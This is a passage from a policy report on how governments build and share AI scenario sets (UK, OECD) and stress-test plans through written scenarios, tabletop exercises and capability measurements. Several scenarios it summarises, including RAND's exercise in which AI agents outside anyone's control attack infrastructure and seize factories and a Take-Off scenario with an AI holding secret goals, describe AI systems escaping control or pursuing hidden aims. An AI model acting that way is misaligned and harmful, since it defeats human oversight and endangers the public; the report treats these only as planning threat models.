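| Parameter | In the shared set | In the department's version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How concentrated development is, and who can afford the best models | Infrastructure and skills to deploy AI at scale, and the dependencies they create |
| Security | Whether AI stays under control, and how well criminals can exploit it | Whether governance can manage risk without making Britain less competitive |
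| Adoption | How widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it | How deeply the system uses AI, and whether that builds British capability or ties it to a supplier |
| Global cooperation | Whether countries cooperate or fight over AI | Whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and its influence on international standards |

The department's list leaves out labour displacement, although the department did examine effects on the workforce. It extended each scenario further into the future to test the system under more extreme conditions. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the results were credible, and revised the scenarios based on their answers.

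These changes made the scenarios more relevant. A hospital manager learns little from hearing that Transformation Economy scores 1 for distribution and access, but can act on a warning that hospitals might become unable to leave their AI supplier. The department also looked at the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and fairness in every scenario, so it could compare results across its three futures. Other departments could copy this method.

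A department that redefines the scenarios' terms can no longer compare its results with other departments' results. Suppose the Home Office and the health department both report that their plans fail when security is low. The Home Office uses "low security" to mean that criminals are ahead of the police, while the health department uses it to mean that rules on AI are too weak or too burdensome, so the two failures need different remedies. Redefining global cooperation as whether Britain builds or buys its AI causes another problem, because the British government partly decides that. The original set left out new British policy so that departments could test it, and this definition puts some of it back in.

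The department's choice of scenarios also leaves some possible failures untested. It didn't use Slow Burn, where a strategy that relies on capable AI to save staff time would be most likely to fail. It also left out Open Frontier, where attackers use free models and outpace defenders. Hospitals with old software would be especially vulnerable there. The three remaining scenarios score 3, 3 and 5 for capability, so they don't share a single assumption of high capability.

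The department could have kept most of the relevance with little extra work. It could first have briefly tested its strategies against all five original scenarios and reported the results in a common format. It could then have built its own version under new names, such as "supplier dependence" instead of "access". The first step would take ten officials about five days per strategy, by the estimate in the section on choosing parameters.

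### Writing out one scenario in detail

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, proposes a more demanding test of a single policy. The group challenges people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own best interests.

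The group argues that many proposals fail at this stage. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may find they don't know who would do what. Someone who wants America to win a race with China has to say what America would do with its lead in the year before China catches up. An international agreement may turn out to depend on countries not looking for ways to break it.

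The group found a flaw in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI system that programs better than any human. While writing the story, the group realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist yet. It added a crash programme for that technology to an earlier part of the story and changed its present-day priorities to match. Northland could find its missing list by the same method, because an official who writes "in March, the ministry starts isolating the systems" has to ask which systems.

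This method lets each side choose a scenario that suits its argument, which a shared set can correct. The AI Futures Project imagines an American company whose AI speeds up research fiftyfold but may be pursuing goals of its own, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law that makes developers liable for harm would hardly affect what happens next, because the company must choose between losing control of its AI and losing the race. A supporter of the law could reply with a scenario in which criminals misuse AI and developers still have to worry about the courts. If both sides had to test the law in both scenarios, they could agree on where it helps and then argue about which scenario is more likely. The AI Futures Project accepts that a supporter could reasonably have a different threat in mind, and suggests that people with modest proposals ask how much they had to change the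 future they expect to make the policy matter.

It also admits that detail can mislead. A story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and people tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it vividly. One reader objected that political leaders often act on pride or whim, so a story in which everybody follows their interests may be unrealistic. The group replied that writers may have characters act against their own interests as long as they explain why.

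The group has since published a full example, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Governments would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power among more companies and countries. In their summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that the plan is not a prediction. To test it against a shared set, planners would apply its policies in each scenario. For example, they could ask whether the delay would hold in Open Frontier, where many countries and companies are already close to the lead.

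### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people have to make decisions themselves, so it can reveal disagreements that a written plan hides. RAND, an American research organisation, has published the most detailed accounts. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise that they ran four times, each time with 11 to 14 people playing the President's senior national security advisers. In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had since spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

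The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for war. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition, and if it was a rogue AI system, they needed China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a clear priority from the exercise was to find out quickly who is behind an attack. The participants also looked for steps that would be right in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. They called these "no-regret" responses, but by the definitions above they are robust, because another response might have done better in a particular case.

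Other RAND exercises had similar results. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. That in turn depended on what each of them understood by "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. People in the same room thus had the same problem as the two plans for "advanced AI by 2030". In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The 119 participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

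Different runs of an exercise are difficult to compare. Two of the 14 participants in the first run of the robot exercise had government experience, compared with all 11 in the fourth, and Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario along the way. If the fourth group had reached different conclusions, it would have been unclear whether the participants or the scenario caused the difference. RAND used a standard note-taking template in the seven games behind *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), in which China exploits American anger about AI. A shared set would need a similar template and a fixed scenario.

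Most of these exercises test a government's response to one crisis. The *AGI × Animals Wargame* comes closer to a stress test because its participants brought strategies they were already using. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to test whether their approach would survive rapid AI progress and international tension. It mostly failed, because moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply kept pushing animal welfare aside, and mass campaigns ran into political crackdowns. But the group tried only one kind of future, so it couldn't tell whether the AI or the international tension had caused the failures.

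### Whether the exercises change decisions

The organisers of these exercises have published far more about what participants said than about what anyone did afterwards. The lists of capabilities that RAND's participants wanted are suggestions, as is the call for immediate government action in *AI National Security Scenarios*. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, published it after a full-day exercise held in 2025 with the office that supports Canada's cabinet.

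Games may change how people think. A participant in a game based on *AI 2027* says so in the title of *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, but this is the account of one person who chose to write about it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams playing governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. The paper draws on the recollections and conclusions of three senior facilitators. The researchers have also evaluated the effect on participants, but left those results for a later paper.

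The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes the clearest example of a decision that followed an exercise. An exercise with about fifteen chief executives in September 2025 launched Project ARIA, which supplies AI to soldiers in the field, automates budgeting work and manages supply chains. After a second exercise in April 2026, the Army intended to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days. This is the Army's own account, and it held the exercises to adopt AI faster, so its leaders might have launched much the same project without them.

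Older evidence has a similar problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Shell used scenarios to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. This is probably the most famous success of scenario planning, but it involves one company in one crisis, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios. In Britain, the Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first set widely and keep asking for it, which shows that officials find the scenarios useful. But in describing the health department's work, the office does not name a strategy that the department changed.

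The AI Futures Project's crash programme is better evidence in one respect, because the group states what it changed and why. Other planners could do the same by publishing their plan before and after the test. The last two entries in the reporting form would help, since a reader could check a year later whether the finance ministry had approved the $80 million.

Governments could also make a failed test harder to ignore. A bank's result in the Federal Reserve's test affects how much capital it must hold, so its managers can't ignore the result. No AI scenario set has similar consequences, but a parliament could require each ministry to respond to every failure in writing, with either a remedy or a reason for accepting the risk.

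To learn whether the tests make a difference, a government would need a comparison group. It could choose seven of thirteen departments at random to run the set this year, have the other six wait until next year, and then count how many in each group changed a budget or a deadline in the meantime. With so few departments, only a large difference would be hard to attribute to chance, such as changes in six of the seven that ran the set and only one of the six that waited.

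## Why governments plan separately and how their scenario sets can be joined

A government can tell its own departments to plan against the same scenarios, but it can't tell another government to do so. AI models and cyberattacks cross borders easily, so a country with a good plan can still suffer because its neighbour prepared for different scenarios.

### What governments plan on in late 2026

In Britain, the Government Office for Science offers every department the same scenario set and hopes that other governments will find it useful too. It labels the report "not a statement of policy", so a department can test a plan against the Take-Off scenario without anyone concluding that ministers expect it to happen.

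More countries contributed to the OECD set, but it is a working paper and does not commit any of them. Hobbs and colleagues thank the delegations of Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. They do not list the United States or China, where the leading developers are.

Some well-known documents from Washington, Brussels and Beijing serve other purposes:

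| Government | Document | What it gives planners |
|---|---|---|
| United States | *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) | More than 90 policy actions, but no alternative futures |
| United States | The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Five scenarios for world politics, with AI as one factor among many |
| European Union | The European Commission's reference foresight scenarios (2023) | Four scenarios for the EU's place in the world in 2040 |
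| China | The "AI Plus" plan (2025) | Targets for the spread of AI devices and agents: over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 |

None of these documents is a set of AI capability scenarios. Any of the three governments may have published one for a narrower field, or may use one in private. But an official abroad can't tell from these documents what level of AI capability a ministry in Washington, Brussels or Beijing is preparing for. China's targets, for example, describe a single future in which almost everybody uses AI, without specifying what AI will be able to do by then.

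Britain and the OECD have separate scenario sets even though the teams behind them were in contact. Hobbs led the drafting of the OECD paper and also advised on the British set. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to produce the British set, and one of its staff contributed to the OECD paper. The two publications share a sentence about what robots can do in the fastest scenario, although the OECD version adds that robots still mostly lag behind people. Planners should therefore be careful about treating the two sets as independent opinions when they agree.

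### Matching the British and OECD sets

The five UK scenarios use three capability trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and takes off in Take-Off. An annex describes the trajectories without the politics and job losses, and planners should compare these descriptions with the OECD scenarios. The full Take-Off scenario is not equivalent to the OECD's Progress Accelerates because it adds an arms race and an AI system with secret goals.

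| OECD scenario | UK trajectory | Match | Main similarities and differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | None | Missing | Even the UK's lowest score means AI well beyond that of 2026 |
| Progress Slows | 1, slowdown | Partial | In both, AI is a useful assistant that completes tasks lasting days. Progress slows after 2025 in the OECD scenario and after 2028 in the UK scenarios |
| Progress Continues | 2, continuation | Close | In both, AI completes month-long tasks, and some robots work outside factories. AI reaches this level in 2029 in one of the two UK scenarios |
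| Progress Accelerates | 3, take-off | Partial | AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work in the OECD scenario. In the UK one, it outperforms experts at virtually all of it from 2029 |

The slowdowns are described similarly, but their different dates lead to large differences in capability. The Government Office for Science cites a doubling time of about seven months. If the software time horizon starts at the OECD's 137 minutes in August 2025 and doubles at that rate until the end of 2028, it reaches 120 hours, or three working weeks. This fits the description of Open Frontier, in which AI can automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. In Progress Slows, the time horizon has reached only 32 hours by then. A cyber agency that prepared for Progress Slows and then claimed to be ready for the UK's slowest trajectory could face much more capable attackers than it had planned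 for.

The scores are also easy to misread, because both sets use a scale from 1 to 5 but the same number means different things in each. A UK capability score of 1 corresponds most closely to the OECD's Progress Slows scenario, where most scores are 3. A UK capability score of 3 corresponds to Progress Continues, where most are 4.

The missing match is easy to overlook because each set has a scenario that seems to be the slow one. Suppose Northland's health ministry employs 1,000 clerks and plans to cut 300 posts by 2030, expecting AI to do the work. It tests the plan in Slow Burn, where AI is as good as a competent assistant at well-defined tasks, and finds that AI could replace all 300. Southland, which uses the OECD set, asks whether the plan would also work in Progress Stalls. A Northland official says yes, because it worked in Northland's slowest scenario. But in Progress Stalls, AI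 stays at about its 2025 level and still needs detailed instructions and checking, so it might replace only 100 clerks. Northland would then be 200 clerks short, and Southland might have copied the plan.

A joined set therefore needs a scenario in which AI progress stalls, but the stall has to begin at a higher level than in the OECD's version, at least for software. The OECD scenario gives AI a software time horizon of about 4 hours in 2030, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

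### Why the planning stays separate

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that rivalry makes states less willing to share their assessments, thresholds and vulnerabilities. Competition also gives states and companies reason to hide what they can do.

Some of what governments know is classified. Suppose Northland's intelligence service learns that a foreign criminal group already has a system that breaks into old hospital software and will probably release it in July 2028. If the health ministry puts that date in a public scenario, the group may realise that it has an informer. If the ministry uses a classified scenario instead, few hospital managers can read it, and Southland's officials may never hear of it.

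Governments also differ in what they stand to lose. In Transformation Economy, much of the profit from AI leaves Britain, which hurts Britain but could benefit the United States. In Take-Off, the American government gets the leading systems first, gives the other Five Eyes countries limited access several months later, and allows a public release several months after that. A British cyber agency could use the months before the public release to find weaknesses in hospital software before criminals have the system. A Brazilian agency might get it on the same day as the criminals, so a plan that works in Britain could fail in Brazil. The UK guide suggests that users ask how people elsewhere would read the scenarios and whether they would prefer a different future, but only those people can answer reliably.

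Disclosing an honest test result can be dangerous. "Our hospitals are exposed for 24 months from January 2029" would help an ally, but also a criminal choosing a target. A published response can also reveal a government's intentions. If Northland announces that it will seize foreign-owned data centres once a rival's AI reaches some level, their owners have time to move the equipment. Mengesha points out that developers keep their plans vague partly to preserve their bargaining power, and governments have the same reason.

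Domestic politics can limit which futures officials may discuss. In November 2026, Donald Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. An American agency might hesitate to publish a test of its plans against Augmented Growth, a scenario in which security depends partly on international standards. A finance ministry might avoid a scenario with recession-level unemployment because newspapers would report it as a forecast.

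Politics also affects the vocabulary. Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the OECD's scenario set, Superintelligence is a variant in which AI surpasses people at all cognitive work. An official who saw the word in an American plan could easily look up the wrong scenario.

### Whether countries leave preparedness to others

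Mengesha mainly argues that incentives work against preparedness. The benefits are spread among everybody a disaster would have hurt, but the burden falls on those who have to slow development, restrict a release or pay for spare emergency capacity. A developer that holds back may lose customers, while its rivals share the extra safety without giving anything up. Precise triggers add to the burden because somebody has to define and monitor them, and a false alarm damages the credibility of whoever raised it.

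Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments with climate change games in which players must jointly contribute enough money to prevent a catastrophe. When players don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who would prefer to cooperate.

The paper has no measurements to support its argument, and most of its examples concern developers. For governments, the argument is stronger for some kinds of preparedness than for others. Northland can spend $80 million to replace its hospital software early, which would avoid $240 million of harm if the free system arrives in January 2029. Nearly all of that benefit stays in Northland, so it has no reason to wait for others to pay. If it does nothing, a more likely reason is that it thinks early arrival is improbable.

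A joint centre for testing new models is different. Suppose it costs $50 million a year and is worth $10 million a year to each of ten countries, whether or not they help to pay for it:

| Countries that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each country that pays | Gain to each country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | – |
| 9 | $5.6 million | $4.4 million | $10 million |
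| 6 | $8.3 million | $1.7 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $10.0 million | $0 | $10 million |
| 1 | $50.0 million | −$40.0 million | $10 million |

The centre is worth twice what it costs, but no country would build it alone, and each would do better if the others paid. Mengesha describes this problem. The table also shows a possible solution, in which six countries build the centre without waiting for the other four and still gain something. A country that valued the centre at more than $50 million might build it alone and let everybody use it.

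Britain and the OECD both give their scenarios away, and scenarios cost little to write compared with hospital software, so free riding doesn't explain why governments lack a common set. It better explains why they may underinvest in emergency teams that would mostly help their neighbours. Free riding would also matter if the world needed AI progress to slow down, since the United States and China would bear most of the cost.

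As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would maintain the library. For each scenario, developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would report what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps in these plans. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

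A registry could reveal mistakes that neither country can find alone. Suppose Northland and Southland both plan to borrow Eastland's 30 emergency specialists if criminals use a free AI system to attack their hospitals. Each plan passes its own country's test. But if criminals attack both countries in the same week, the two plans need 60 specialists, and Eastland may want to keep its own at home. Someone who compares the two filings can find this problem without a treaty.

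However, the registry would only reduce uncertainty about what others intend to do. It wouldn't reveal how capable AI has to be before it causes a disaster, which is closer to what the players in the climate games didn't know. Mengesha also admits that organisations may file plans that they can't or won't carry out, and that tidy filings may make everyone too confident. Bonds are harder to use between countries, because no authority could easily collect from Eastland if it broke its promise. A better check would be an exercise in which Northland asks Eastland to send ten specialists for a day and counts how many arrive.

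Mengesha considers worldwide coordination unrealistic for now and suggests starting with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries, or trials in one sector. These should use compatible procedures so that they can be joined later.

### The channels that already exist

The International AI Safety Report brings the four scenarios to readers beyond the OECD's own. The OECD says the report drew on its paper, in which Hobbs and colleagues thank the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and members of its writing team for their input. Governments that read the report therefore share some background, but reading it does not commit them to testing any plans.

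The OECD also has an Expert Group on AI Futures, whose members used scenario exercises to look for actions that would lead to good futures and away from bad ones (OECD, 2024). This is closer to backcasting than to a stress test.

A shared scenario set needs somebody to judge whether AI has reached a time horizon of 167 working hours, and the network of AI safety institutes could supply the measurements. Its ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have relevant experience, having tested the same models together to compare their methods. In late 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. But the institutes can't run the stress tests for health or finance ministries, which know their own plans best. Another limitation is that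 China was not a founding member.

The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. Officials discussed it during trade consultations, according to a 21 September report (Zhang, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

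The plans then became somewhat more specific. On November 10, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the two sides had yet to settle the channel's details, according to Veja. They were also still arguing about AI chips. The leaders' next meeting was expected to be at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

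According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese state news agency's version, which Rediff also quotes, Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither account explains how one country would check on the other, so defence planners should keep the autonomous drone swarms of Take-Off in their tests.

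Nothing in these accounts suggests that the two governments will share scenarios or test results. They could still use a scenario to test the alert channel. Each government would receive the same invented incident, such as AI agents of unknown origin attacking power stations in both countries, and record when it contacted the other and what it disclosed. In RAND's exercise about a robot insurgency, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed, so a quick and credible denial could be valuable. Neither government would have to reveal its own triggers or weaknesses to learn whether the other responds.

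### How central banks share climate scenarios

Central banks have gone much further in planning for climate change. Eight central banks and supervisors, including the Bank of England and the People's Bank of China, founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) in 2017. It later grew to more than 140 members. Its scenarios describe how climate policy and climate damage could affect the economy, and anyone can download the data.

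| Task | Who does it in the NGFS | Who could do it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the scenarios | Staff from member institutions, by consensus | Officials from the participating governments |
| Modelling | Research institutes and universities | Safety institutes and independent evaluators, for the capability path |
| Administration | The Banque de France | One willing government, or the OECD |
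| Running and adapting the tests | Each central bank or supervisor | Each government |

The members own the scenarios together, but they don't have to agree on a model. Several research teams run the scenarios through different integrated assessment models, and users can compare the results. Private foundations have helped pay for the modelling, so each central bank has less reason to leave the cost to others.

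Members can adapt the scenarios because the network's publications don't bind them. In 2021 the Bank of England based three scenarios on the network's work. In the hottest one, much of the damage would have come after the test's 30-year period, so the Bank moved damage it would expect between 2050 and 2080 into those 30 years. This made the test more demanding, but its dates no longer matched those in other countries' tests.

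In a 2023 trial, the Federal Reserve kept the common and individual parts separate. It asked six large banks to analyse two of the network's scenarios. Each bank also estimated its losses from a severe hurricane in the northeastern United States and from another disaster in a region it chose to suit its business. Readers could compare the banks' estimated hurricane losses and also learn about risks that only one bank faced.

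Critics have said that the network's damage estimates were too low and, later, that they relied on faulty research. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), by British actuaries and climate scientists, argued that widely used climate scenarios badly understated the danger of severe warming, partly because they left out tipping points. The following year, the network adopted much higher estimates from a new paper in *Nature*. Other researchers then found that unreliable data for Uzbekistan had distorted the results, and the paper was retracted in December 2025. Every central bank that had used the new estimates had the same problem at the same time. However, many people check an estimate that is so widely used, and an error in one country's private model might have gone unnoticed for longer.

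The network has also survived the loss of a powerful member. The Federal Reserve joined in 2020 and left in January 2025, but the other members could continue because the secretariat was in Paris and the data were public. An American departure would do more damage to an AI network, because many of the leading developers are American and their unreleased models provide some of the best evidence about where AI is heading.

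Central banks also have an easier task because they do similar work and have little reason to hide their views on climate from one another. An AI network would be more like theirs if it began with health and cyber agencies rather than defence ministries.

### A public core with private additions

Governments could share a small public core and keep their most sensitive assumptions to themselves:

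| | Common public core | Private national additions |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Capability paths, who has access, and dates | Threat intelligence, named weaknesses and intended responses |
| Who can change it | The participating governments together | The government that wrote them |
| Who sees the results | Everybody, at least in outline | That government and any allies it chooses |
| Main use | Comparing plans between countries | Finding weaknesses that the core misses |
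| Main drawback | It leaves out what only intelligence services know | Outsiders can't check them |

The core could combine four capability levels, including a new stall, with two kinds of access, which makes eight scenarios. Either anybody can download the best models, or only vetted customers can use them. If eight is too many, the governments could agree on three or four that they all run.

Northland could then calculate the hospitals' exposure twice, first without its secret and then with it. In the public scenario, the free system arrives in January 2029 and the hospitals are exposed for 24 months. In the private scenario, it arrives in July 2028 and they are exposed for 30 months. Northland would publish the result for the core and use the private result to decide how quickly to act.

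Northland doesn't have to publish the exact figure either. Mengesha recommends giving different readers different levels of access, so Northland could prepare three versions of the same result. The public would read that exposure lasts "more than a year". Southland's government would get the figure of 24 months, and only Northland's own officials would see which hospitals are affected. However, the public could no longer tell whether Northland had reduced its exposure from 24 months to 18.

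More seriously, a correct public result can still mislead allies. Suppose Southland's hospitals will switch to new software in December 2028. Southland passes the core test, and its officials relax. Northland knows that the free system will probably arrive five months before the switch, but mentions only January 2029 in its public report.

Northland could state in its report that a private scenario had changed its plans. Southland would then know to ask through a confidential channel. But the criminal group might read the same statement and suspect that Northland had discovered its system. If several governments took part, they could publish only a total, such as "private scenarios changed the plans of three of eight governments". That would hide Northland better, but Southland would have a harder time knowing whom to ask. Even with a public core, close allies would still need to share some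 intelligence directly.

Northland's private scenario needs its own name, as does any adapted version of a shared set. Otherwise, Northland could publish a figure for "early arrival" that assumes July 2028 while Southland's figure assumes January 2029.

Northland and Southland could start with hospital software, where they already face the same criminals and use the same contractor. They would need to agree on a few public scenarios, a common way to count months of exposure, and a confidential contact in each ministry. A third country could join by running the same public scenarios, without seeing what the first two told each other in private.

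## Updating the set without losing comparability

A third country that joined Northland and Southland in 2028 would be testing its hospitals against scenarios first written in 2026. If the scenarios hadn't changed, the country could compare its results with all the earlier ones, but it might be preparing for AI that criminals had already had for a year. If the scenarios had been rewritten, it would be preparing for the right threat but would lose the comparison. Every shared set has this conflict, but it is unusually severe for AI. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, while replacing a hospital's software takes two years.

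### The OECD paths against later measurements

The OECD offers its four scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments. In one of them, Progress Stalls, the software time horizon is only 274 minutes in 2030, twice GPT-5's starting value. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR added it to its chart on 19 December. In January 2026, the month before the OECD paper appeared, METR put the model's horizon at 320 minutes, already above the scenario's 2030 figure.

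This comparison is not quite fair, because the 320 minutes come from METR's newer tasks, on which GPT-5 also has a longer horizon. A fair test uses the same tasks for the starting value and the later model:

| | METR's original tasks | METR's tasks of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the starting point | 137 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Progress Stalls in 2030 (one doubling) | 274 minutes | 428 minutes |
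| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | About 720 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | At least 960 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 barely passes the 2030 value on the original tasks, where METR's interval runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, and falls short on the newer ones. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the 320 minutes could be as low as 256. Claude Opus 4.5's results alone therefore don't establish whether the 2030 value has been passed.

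The evidence is much stronger for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimate, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, and the correction lowered it to about 12 hours. That is well above 428 minutes, although the low end of the first estimate's interval, 360 minutes, is below it. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview followed in May, at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks include relatively few that the latest models can't do. This mostly makes it uncertain how far above 16 hours the model is, and is a poor reason to think the true figure is below seven hours.

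These measurements refute one number in one scenario, the software time horizon in Progress Stalls. AI progress could still stall later, at a higher level. The measurements also don't test the scenario's assumptions about robots, social skills or creativity.

They don't settle the question even for all computer work. On OpenAI's own research tasks, AI still had not reached a 50% horizon of 274 minutes in October 2026. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In a scenario set that tracked real work at OpenAI, a 274-minute horizon would still be an open possibility.

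The other three scenarios were also too low at first. All four paths are nearly identical for the first seven months. In February 2026 they stood at about 4 hours with the older starting value, or 6.5 hours with the newer one, while Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours. Progress Accelerates differs from the others in how the doubling time changes later, so one high reading can't establish that the world is in that scenario.

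Planners may have to wait a long time to find out which path AI is on. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from about half to about twice the central estimate, so a single model's measurement can clearly separate Progress Slows from Progress Accelerates only when one path is about four times as high as the other. The paths reach that gap in January 2028, at 19 and 77 hours. Both values are above 16 hours, so even then planners could not have used METR's January 2026 tasks to tell them apart.

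The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should help, but the update also gives planners a third version of the measure. They can't convert old values into new ones with a single multiplier. When METR moved to its second set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

Fithian offers a more careful way to compare horizons by fitting a curve, based on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that converts the time a task takes people into how hard it is for AI. He recommends publishing diagnostic charts alongside the horizons, especially when a test grows to include longer tasks. The simplest precaution for scenario authors is to ask METR for several models' results on both the old and new tasks before changing a starting value.

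### What Britain changed in its second set

The Government Office for Science developed its first scenario set quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. The document is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025. By then, its account of the leading models, which included PaLM 2 and Llama 2, was well over a year old. The office published the replacement in June 2026.

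In its new edition, the Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks the best models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This is a factor of 180, or one doubling every three months. Yet the report's evidence annex still gives an older doubling time of about seven months, from research published in 2025.

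The office kept the method, the five-point scale, the end date of 2030 and the rule against new British policy. It rewrote all the evidence and all the narratives. It also separated labour displacement from adoption, moved constraints such as computing power from the access axis to the capability axis, and renamed "safety" as "security". An annex matches the old scenarios with the new ones and explains the changes in their scores, but a comparison of the two sets turns up several changes that it leaves out:

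| First set | 2026 set | Changes the annex explains | Changes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1, adoption from 2 to 1 | – |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | – |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Capability from 4 to 3, security from 5 to 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Security from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 5 to 4 |
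| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – | – |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario | – |

Four of the ten changes are missing. A department that tested a plan in AI Disrupts the Workforce and again in Transformation Economy might credit its own work for a better result, even though the new scenario also assumes less capable AI.

The lower score may not mean that the scenario assumes less capable AI, because the scale has changed too. The office now defines both ends of each axis relative to the situation in 2026. Open Frontier scores 1, down from 3 for AI "Wild West", but its AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, while the systems in AI "Wild West" were only "moderately capable". Plotting the two scores on one chart would therefore show capability falling when the described capability rose.

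The previous edition is hard to cite. The 2026 report dates it to January 2024, April 2024 and April 2025 in different places. A version number would have prevented this inconsistency.

### A climate scenario that outlived its label

Climate researchers have had the opposite problem: they kept using a scenario after many of them had stopped finding it plausible. That scenario, RCP8.5, is the highest of the four forcing pathways, and its developers chose it to represent the upper end of the published scenarios without climate policy. The other three pathways assumed some effort to limit emissions, so researchers who wanted to show a future without such effort had only RCP8.5, and many called it "business as usual".

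In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this label was misleading. RCP8.5 generally requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and they thought existing policies would lead to much less warming. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 stayed within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that projections for fossil fuels were well below the pathway.

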